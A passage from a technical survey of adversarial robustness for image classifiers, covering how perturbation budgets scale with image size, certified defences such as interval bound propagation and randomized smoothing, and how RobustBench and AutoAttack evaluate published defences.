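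### Scaling with the square root of the dimension

An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. If each value changes by the same amount in both images, the sum of the squared changes is 49 times as large for the ImageNet image, and its square root, the L2 norm, is 7 times as large. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet.

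Santurkar and colleagues used this value for restricted ImageNet. They say that they chose their other budgets by scaling 0.5 roughly in proportion to the square root of d. The match to this rule was loose. They used 3 for full ImageNet and 5 for small datasets on which they turned horses into zebras and summer scenes into winter ones. Starting from 0.5 for CIFAR-10, the rule gives 5 only for images of 320 by 320 pixels. They considered the precise values unimportant for their purpose.

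Tsipras and colleagues hadn't followed this rule. Scaling their budget of 0.314 to 224 by 224 pixels gives 2.2, more than twice the budget of 1 they used on restricted ImageNet.

One argument for the rule comes from enlarging a CIFAR-10 image by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. A perturbation of L2 length 0.5 in the original then has length 3.5, which exceeds a fixed budget of 0.5 even though the perturbation looks the same apart from its size. Spread evenly over the larger image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by only a third of a grey level.

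L-infinity budgets need no adjustment of this kind, because copying a pixel doesn't change the largest change to any one value. The total change grows anyway:

| Image | L-infinity budget | L2 length if every value changes fully | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 4/255 | 0.87 | 48 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2,361 |
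| ImageNet, 299 by 299 | 4/255 | 8.12 | 4,207 |

The standard ImageNet budget allows half as much change to each pixel value as the CIFAR-10 budget, but because ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels, the total L2 change can be 3.5 times as large. Larger images also give the attacker more options, because they have room for fine patterns that don't exist at 32 by 32.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend their conversion rule partly because it keeps the average ratio between the size of the image and the size of the perturbation constant, which they suggest could correspond to a fixed threshold of human perception. They didn't test this on people, and they say that finding a norm that matches perception is a separate project.

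### Vulnerability and image size

Equal visibility doesn't imply equal difficulty. In the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed in 2014, vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, if the average weight stayed fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by pointing out that networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights. The usual way of setting the initial weights gives them a typical size of about 1/√d, so that a unit's output doesn't grow with its number of inputs. An L-infinity attack then changes the output by about

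$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

They proved that the same growth holds for deep networks at the start of training. Their proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks whose units pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. It assumes that:

- this step switches off half of each unit's inputs, whatever the weights are;
- the units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice;
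- the weights average zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated;
- every pixel reaches the output through the same pattern of connections, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the edges of the image.

Under these assumptions,

$$\|\partial_x L\|_q \propto d^{\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_p\,\|\partial_x L\|_q \propto \sqrt{d}$$

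where the second result uses budgets converted by their rule. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels therefore makes an untrained network seven times as vulnerable at a fixed L-infinity budget. The same is true in L2 if the budget rises from 0.5 to 3.5.

If the L2 budget stays at 0.5, the theory predicts that the attack gets no stronger as images grow, because the length of the gradient doesn't depend on d. The change per pixel shrinks, though. Scaling the budget by the square root of d keeps that change constant but makes the attack stronger. An L-infinity attack on an untrained network would stay equally strong only if its budget fell from 8/255 at 32 by 32 to about 1.1/255 at 224 by 224. The usual 4/255 on ImageNet, which researchers adopted largely for practical reasons, is well above that.

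Training could have changed this, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained a similar network with the same number of parameters at each size, then attacked it by changing each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of a grey level. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradient values still grew with the square root of d, and vulnerability grew with it. Clean accuracy was the same at every size.

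Adversarial training with PGD made vulnerability depend less on image size and, when strong enough, removed the dependence. Clean accuracy barely fell until the dependence had nearly gone. Adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32.

Enlarging an image adds no detail, so the researchers also built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and made smaller copies of them. Without adversarial training, networks were again more vulnerable on larger images. But adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the smaller copies, presumably because the extra detail helped.

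### Limits of the result

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about weights hold at the start of training and fail afterwards. They treat the formulas as order-of-magnitude estimates and rely on experiments for trained networks. The theorems also exclude residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the assumption about variance. Mądry and colleagues used residual networks on CIFAR-10, as do many entries on RobustBench. Averaging neighbouring values inside a network, a common design choice, also reduces the gradients.

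Gradient size is also an imperfect measure of vulnerability, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss and its gradient without changing any classification. The test perturbations were tiny, and larger ones may behave differently. Adversarial training also reduces the effect, which is probably the most important limitation for the standard budgets, since almost every network that scores well at them was adversarially trained. The factor of seven is a prediction for undefended networks and is little help in predicting how a robust CIFAR-10 network should compare with a robust ImageNet one.

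Researchers also disagree about the cause. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2019) derived a dependence on dimension from assumptions about the data, such as points spread over concentric spheres. If the data are responsible, better training can't remove the problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs don't satisfy such assumptions. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so higher resolution should make classification easier, and they attribute the problem to the classifiers.

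Tsipras and colleagues give a simple example of the data-based view. Each input has one feature that matches the label most of the time, for example 95%, and d weaker features whose means are each offset slightly towards the correct label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right over 99% of the time if each offset is at least 3/√d standard deviations. An attacker who shifts every feature by twice the offset can make all the weak features favour the wrong label on average. The smallest offset that gives this accuracy falls as 1/√d, and so does the epsilon needed to reverse it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues obtained the same rate from the weights. In this example no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

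The enlarged CIFAR-10 images show that larger images can make a network vulnerable even when they contain no extra information, and that training can undo this effect. They don't show whether real high-resolution photographs contain many weak features like those in this example. The better results on full-size ImageNet photographs are some evidence against the data-based view, but they come from one 12-class dataset.

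### L1 budgets

For the L1 norm, the conversion rule multiplies an L-infinity budget by d itself, so 8/255 on CIFAR-10 becomes 96. Researchers use far smaller L1 budgets. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses two budgets for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the larger of which is 4, enough to change each value by a third of a grey level if spread evenly. Its budgets for ordinary ImageNet networks are five times as large, whereas the conversion rule would make them 49 times as large.

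For adversarially trained networks, the researchers chose budgets at which attacks on each network succeeded sometimes but not nearly always, up to 12 on CIFAR-10 and 255 on ImageNet. These budgets make differences between attacks visible, but the researchers point out that the larger ones can't be used to compare networks.

They mainly asked how much an L1 attack depends on a few large changes. They kept the L1 budget and added a limit on the change to any single value, tightening it step by step from no limit to 2/255. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, a limit of 32/255 or lower always preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L1 budget of 20, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a limit and on 85.0% with a limit of 4/255. With changes of 4/255 each, the L1 budget of 20 is enough to change about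 1,275 of the image's 150,528 values.

So L1 attacks on ordinary networks mostly don't need the large isolated changes that distinguish them from L-infinity attacks. Against networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the stronger of two attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every limit tried, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That would make sense if training had protected the networks against small changes spread over the image but not against larger ones. However, the other attack kept its success under a limit of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

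The attacks are not fully reliable. An attack on one ImageNet transformer succeeded 63.5% of the time with no limit on perturbation size and 78.8% of the time with a limit of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the unlimited attack must have missed many that would have worked.

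## Certified defences: several budgets and a changing order of methods

A failed attack doesn't prove that no perturbation would have worked. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show this with an MNIST digit 8 at a budget of 0.1. PGD took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and found no perturbation that caused a misclassification. An exhaustive search then found one within the same budget that caused the network to classify the digit as a 2.

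A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's prediction on a given image. Papers on certified defences usually report results for more than one budget per dataset. On CIFAR-10, a method that leads at 2/255 can trail at 8/255.

### Bounds passed through the network

An image is safe if the score f_y of the correct class stays above the score f_i of every other class throughout the ball, so a verifier needs the smallest possible lead:

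$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{i\ne y}\;\left[f_y(x+\delta)-f_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

Finding the smallest lead exactly is too slow for large networks, so faster methods compute a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the image is certified. If it isn't, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest of these methods. Each pixel value starts with an interval from ε below to ε above its original value, and the method works out an interval for every unit, one layer after another. If a layer's inputs have interval midpoints μ and half-widths r, a layer with weights W and biases b gives

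$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero, applies to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

Intervals are loose because they don't record which units move together. Suppose two units both pass on the same pixel value and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −2ε and 2ε.

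Linear relaxations avoid this by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input, so the two copies of the pixel cancel. The difficulty is ReLU. A unit whose input z stays on one side of zero is already linear, but if z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines have to enclose the output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

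Substituting these lines layer by layer gives one linear lower bound on the lead, with coefficients A and a constant c. Its minimum over an L-infinity ball is easy to compute:

$$\text{lead} \;\ge\; Ax + c - \varepsilon\|A\|_1$$

Wong and Kolter trained networks on bounds of this kind in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). CROWN, a later relaxation, sets α to 0 or 1 for each unit, whichever encloses the ReLU more closely.

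Certified training uses such bounds in place of an attack. It minimises the loss at the worst scores the bounds allow. Those scores may overstate the true worst case, whereas PGD may understate it. Gowal and colleagues timed the methods on a small MNIST network. One pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with interval bounds, 8.5 with PGD and two minutes with the linear relaxation.

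### Randomized smoothing

The other main family of certificates ignores the inside of the network. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved how far this label is safe. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

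$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

According to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A and certify nothing when p_A is below 0.5. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, which is noise of about 64 grey levels, the requirements are:

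| L2 radius | Probability the top label needs |
|---|---|
| 0.141 (36/255) | 71.4% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.435 | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% |

On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball of radius 0.435 is just large enough to contain every L-infinity perturbation of up to 2/255. For 8/255 the radius has to be 1.74, which is hard to certify by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the pixel range, and few classifiers could still recognise the image.

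Cohen and colleagues showed that the class probabilities used in randomized smoothing are enough to certify robustness to every perturbation within an L2 ball, but that no proof using only these probabilities can certify any perturbation outside it. This is why smoothing results are mostly in L2, while results from interval bounds and linear relaxations are mostly in L-infinity.

Smoothing also gives each image its own radius, so a researcher can certify first and choose budgets afterwards. The choice of σ still matters, since more noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

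### Where the certified budgets came from

Work on L-infinity certificates now mostly uses five combinations of dataset and budget. The table shows an early result for each of the four combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one result on downscaled ImageNet images.

| Dataset and budget | Early result | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter, 2017 | 94.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018 | 56.9% |
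| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018 | 21.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 6.1% |

The fifth combination is 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of 64 by 64 pixel images. Gowal and colleagues had used the same budget at the same image size, so their work is a likely source.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) describe 8/255 as "the amount typically considered in empirical works", which suggests that they took it from there. They don't say why they also used 2/255. Researchers may have chosen the smaller budgets because certificates at the budgets used in empirical work were too weak to be informative.

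The guess fits MNIST, where their best single network had 96.3% certified accuracy at 0.1 and 56.9% at 0.3. It also fits ImageNet, where a larger budget would have left little certified accuracy to report. Gowal and colleagues presented 6.1% as the first result to improve on trivial bounds, "even for small perturbations". A classifier that always gives the same answer has 0.1% certified accuracy on 1,000 classes.

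The availability of informative results fits CIFAR-10 less well as an explanation, because it accounts for the continued use of 2/255 better than for the original choice. The first result at 2/255 was only twice the 10% that a constant answer would get, and no better than what Wong and colleagues soon achieved at 8/255. But they also raised certified accuracy at 2/255 to 53.9%, which gave others a good reason to keep using that budget.

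Precedent is probably now the main reason for using these budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses all five combinations "to align with recent literature". At 0.1 on MNIST, the six methods it compares all score between 98.1% and 98.5%, so this budget no longer separates them. On CIFAR-10, 16/255 did not become standard, even though a 2019 result at that budget reached 23.2%, higher than the first result at 2/255.

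L2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5 are common in work on smoothing, and 0.5 matches the usual empirical budget. The smaller radius of 36/255 is common for networks whose design limits how fast their output can change, but its origin is unclear.

*BernBRS* (2026), which trains networks built from Bernstein polynomials, explicitly adjusts its training budget based on results. It starts at a tenth of the target budget. After each pass over the training data, it multiplies the budget by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. It measures that accuracy on 2,000 test images, so the test set influences the training.

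Certified training also often uses a larger budget than testing. Gowal and colleagues got their best results at 0.3 on MNIST with networks trained at 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 they trained at 1.1 times the test budget.

### The reversal between 2/255 and 8/255

Gowal and colleagues compared interval bounds with the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then combined the two approaches in CROWN-IBP, which they presented in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). CROWN-IBP passes intervals forward to bound the hidden units, then works backwards from the output with a linear relaxation. For each method, the table shows the single CIFAR-10 network with the highest certified accuracy.

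| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (Wong and colleagues) | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| Interval bounds (Gowal and colleagues) | 70.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues) | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 33.1% |

The linear relaxation beats interval bounds by 3.9 points at 2/255 but loses by 10.2 points at 8/255. Testing only at 2/255 would suggest that tighter bounds make better training methods, while testing only at 8/255 would suggest the opposite.

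The evidence for the reversal is stronger at 8/255 than at 2/255. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks with the linear relaxation themselves, it certified 50.04% of images at 2/255, nearly identical to the 50.02% for interval bounds. At 8/255, the linear relaxation certified 20.8% and interval bounds 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues learned from the earlier team that the 32.0% result required an additional PGD loss in training. Without that loss, interval bounds certified 27.1%, still well above the linear relaxation.

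The networks also differed in size. The linear relaxation was too slow for Gowal and colleagues to train their largest network with it. On MNIST, where they compared the two methods more widely, interval bounds did better at every budget, but the margin varied greatly, from 97.8% against 97.0% at 0.1 to 92.0% against 73.1% at 0.3.

The best recipe for CROWN-IBP depends on the budget too. During training it mixes the two lower bounds on the lead, m, with a weight β:

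$$(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

For most budgets, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0, ending with pure interval bounds. At 2/255, they kept it at 1 throughout.

Wong and colleagues also reported 63.6% at 2/255 for a cascade, a series of networks in which each image goes to the first network that can certify it. That figure is doubtful as a guarantee, because the first network may certify an image but not an altered version of it. The altered version then goes to the next network, which may label it differently.

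### How the bounds shape the network

It seems odd that a looser bound could train a better network. Part of the explanation is that training changes the network until the bound fits it. For two linear layers W₁ and w₂, and ignoring ReLU, the largest possible change in the output and the change that interval bounds allow for are

$$\text{exact: } \varepsilon\,\|w_2W_1\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{interval: } \varepsilon\,|w_2|\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}$$

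where **1** is a column of ones. The two differ only when contributions from the layers cancel. Certified training penalises the interval value, so it pushes the network towards weights that rarely cancel. For such a network, the interval bound is nearly exact.

Gowal and colleagues measured the effect by checking their trained networks with a much more precise solver. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of images and the solver certified 32.0%. At 2/255, the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%. The larger budget strengthens the penalty, and the network adapts to it more completely.

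This regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights) lowers clean accuracy because it rules out combinations of features that are harmless but hard to bound with intervals. The trade-off is less worthwhile at a small budget, because few ReLU units then have inputs that can cross zero, and a linear relaxation is nearly exact without reshaping the network.

The relaxation gets looser as the budget grows. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 3, the relaxation's upper line passes through 0.75 at zero, where the true output is 0. Doubling the range doubles this error, and a larger budget also affects more units. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that their loss acts as a regulariser with weight ε and that it left many filters at exactly zero. At 8/255 their larger convolutional network certified fewer images than their small one, 16.6% against 20.8%, so the extra capacity apparently went unused.

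Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network while raising the perturbation budget from 0 to 0.3. With the linear relaxation, the second layer's weights began to shrink at a budget of about 0.2, as the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error rose much less. They conjectured that linear relaxations regularise too heavily at large budgets.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) instead points to how easily gradient descent can minimise each bound. CROWN's bound jumps as the weights change, because α switches between 0 and 1. DeepZ, another relatively tight relaxation, has no such jumps but is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, even early in training. Interval bounds change smoothly. These differences explain why tight relaxations train badly in general, but not, by themselves, why they did well at 2/255. The two explanations are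 compatible, but the conjecture by Zhang and colleagues fits the reversal more directly.

A bound that is tighter on most networks can be looser on a particular one. Zhang and colleagues certified a network trained with interval bounds at 8/255 in three ways. Interval bounds certified 26.7% of the images, CROWN 17.3% and the relaxation of Wong and colleagues 8.6%. At 0.3 on MNIST, the same comparison gave 89.3%, 34.7% and 2.2%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a low figure may only reflect a poor match between the two.

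### Certified accuracies in 2026

Most recent methods mix attacks with interval bounds. In the simplest version, the training loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

so α = 0 is adversarial training and α = 1 is pure interval training (this α is unrelated to the slope in the ReLU bound). After training, a slower verifier tries to prove what the interval bounds couldn't. Melis and colleagues add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. Their new network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones.

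The table shows their networks beside these teachers, tested with AutoAttack at the same budgets.

| Dataset and budget | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.0% | 94.6% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
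| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

These are the highest certified accuracies in their comparison except at 8/255, where SortNet reached 40.4%. SortNet is designed so that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. An image is therefore certified without a verifier if the correct class leads by more than 2ε. At 2/255, though, SortNet scored 56.9%, sixth of the seven methods, so the order still depends on the budget.

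The comparison with pure interval training also depends on the budget. In a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, whose figures Melis and colleagues use, interval training reached 56.0% at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. The newer method beats it by 9.1 points at the smaller budget and 0.6 at the larger one. The 56.0% is also higher than all three figures from 2018 and 2019, including those for the linear relaxation and CROWN-IBP, so interval training's disadvantage at 2/255 was partly due to how it was tuned and verified.

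The leading recent methods are too close together for a firm ranking. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also uses a teacher but trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. The method scored 64.6% at 2/255 in De Palma's own experiments, but 59.8% when Melis and colleagues retrained it with their teacher and settings. That 4.8-point difference is nearly ten times the 0.5-point lead between the two published results.

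On MNIST, certification has caught up with adversarial training. The 94.0% certified accuracy at 0.3 is higher than the 2017 challenge network's 88.00% accuracy under the best attack, and Gowal and colleagues had already certified 92.0% in 2018. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is still far below accuracy under attack. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4%, while the top network on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.7% on clean images.

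Much of that gap comes from differences between the networks. The leader is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, while Melis and colleagues used seven-layer networks. Their adversarially trained teacher scored 42.0% under AutoAttack, only 6.2 points above its student's certified accuracy. But the difference in size partly reflects a limitation of certification, since exact verification is very slow on large networks.

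The teachers have almost no certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten images per teacher and could not prove any of them safe within 1,000 seconds per image. The teacher at 2/255 still withstood AutoAttack on 72.4% of its test images, so failure to certify a network is weak evidence that it is vulnerable.

### A gap of 0.4 points

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench includes a five-layer CROWN-IBP network. At 8/255 it has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two, a gap of 40 images out of 10,000 in the test set. For nearly every other network on the list, the only known lower bound is close to zero.

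However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on the same list has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it classifies attacked images almost as accurately as the certified network classifies clean ones. Someone who needs a guarantee at 8/255 gives up 42 points of clean accuracy and probably about 11 points of robust accuracy, although the certified network is also much smaller.

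A narrow gap does not by itself make a classifier good. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has 10% clean, certified and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it has no gap. Melis and colleagues showed the trade-off on TinyImageNet by training networks with eight values of α. As they reduced the weight on interval bounds, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply once the bounds had too little influence on training.

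## RobustBench: one number per dataset and norm

Unlike most papers on certified defences, RobustBench uses a single budget for each dataset and norm and ranks networks by their robust accuracy at that budget. It grew out of a smaller leaderboard for AutoAttack and still uses that attack. The 2026 paper *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* calls AutoAttack the benchmark's standard tool.

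Croce and colleagues used budgets "established in the literature". They say these were chosen so that every image within the ball keeps its true label. But the papers that popularized 8/255 on CIFAR-10 did not report testing whether people still gave the attacked images their original labels.

### Four attacks in sequence

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack because many defences had looked strong only under badly tuned attacks. PGD users must pick a step size, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack fixes every setting except the norm and the budget.

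Two of its attacks are versions of PGD called APGD, which adjust their step size as they run. Each run takes 100 steps and starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. At set points, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Croce and Hein show this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD had nothing to follow. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant changes none of its answers, but it was enough to make the attack work. The other version therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale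 of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

z_y is the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator scale equally. APGD with cross-entropy left the network by Atzmon and colleagues with 79.67% accuracy, while APGD with a targeted form of the new loss left it with 41.16%.

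The targeted form pushes the image towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Older ImageNet tests used one random target, but AutoAttack tries every likely class and counts any success, so targeting makes its test harder. On CIFAR and ImageNet networks, the targeted form lowered accuracy further than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons.

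The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, is the gradient-free random search from the MNIST challenge and can query the network up to 5,000 times. On MNIST, it was the strongest of the four against nearly every network, probably because of the thresholds these networks learn.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so a weak attack can't raise the score, as it could in the 2017 NeurIPS competition, which averaged results over attacks. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

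### Which classifiers may enter

An attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness, so Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that standard attacks can test properly. They set three conditions:

- The classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. Thermometer encoding fails this condition.
- It must always give the same answer for the same image. Stochastic activation pruning doesn't.
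- It must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

The organisers argue that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder, but they make an exception for those with proofs, such as randomized smoothing. They admit that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

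A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the organisers test themselves. If another attack lowers the network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column and ranks the network by it. AutoAttack also prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients should rarely find much that the gradient attacks missed. The organisers added this warning after testing a network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Its claimed accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and running the Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

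The extra column now matters near the top of the CIFAR-10 list. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took adversarially trained networks and added an operator that suppresses small variations of a feature around its average. The operator raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, which they reported as a record. RobustBench now also lists a result for APGD with an approximate gradient for the operator, the same technique that had broken thermometer encoding. That attack reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy without the operator, so 75.28% no longer counts as a record.

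### Published claims under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, they measured a lower accuracy than the papers reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, or at 0.031 for the network by Xiao and colleagues.

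| Defence | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New softmax loss without adversarial training (Pang and colleagues) | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation (Chan and colleagues) | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Restricted hidden space (Mustafa and colleagues) | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Strongest activations only (Xiao and colleagues) | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% |
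| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 92.8% | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Two more published defences on RobustBench also have almost no robustness left, manifold regularisation at 1.35% and clustering training (ClusTR) at 0.00%.

The defences that lost about half their claimed accuracy probably misled people more than those that fell to zero, because their claims put them ahead of every other defence. The 68.7% claimed for adversarial interpolation in 2019 would still rank eighth on the April 2026 list, but the network is 89th. APGD with cross-entropy left it with 71.4% accuracy, so a longer attack of the usual kind wouldn't have exposed the problem. APGD with the other loss reduced accuracy to 37.5%.

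### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. By August 2018, the best attack in that network's own challenge had reduced its accuracy to 44.71%.

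Networks trained without extra real photographs form one path between the two. They are all wide residual networks, and a label such as 70-16 means 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width.

| Year | Network | Main change from the row above | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34-10 | | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 34-10 | new training loss (TRADES) | 53.08% | 9.0 |
| 2020 | 70-16 | larger network, better training settings | 57.14% | 4.1 |
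| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic images, data augmentation | 64.20% | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million images from a better generator | 70.69% | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 94-16 | larger network, 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% | 3.0 |

Synthetic images account for much of the rise. From 2020 to 2023, accuracy rose by 13.6 points, nearly half of the total gain, while the network stayed the same size. Other details of training also changed, so the breakdown is approximate, and choosing different entries from the list would divide the gain differently.

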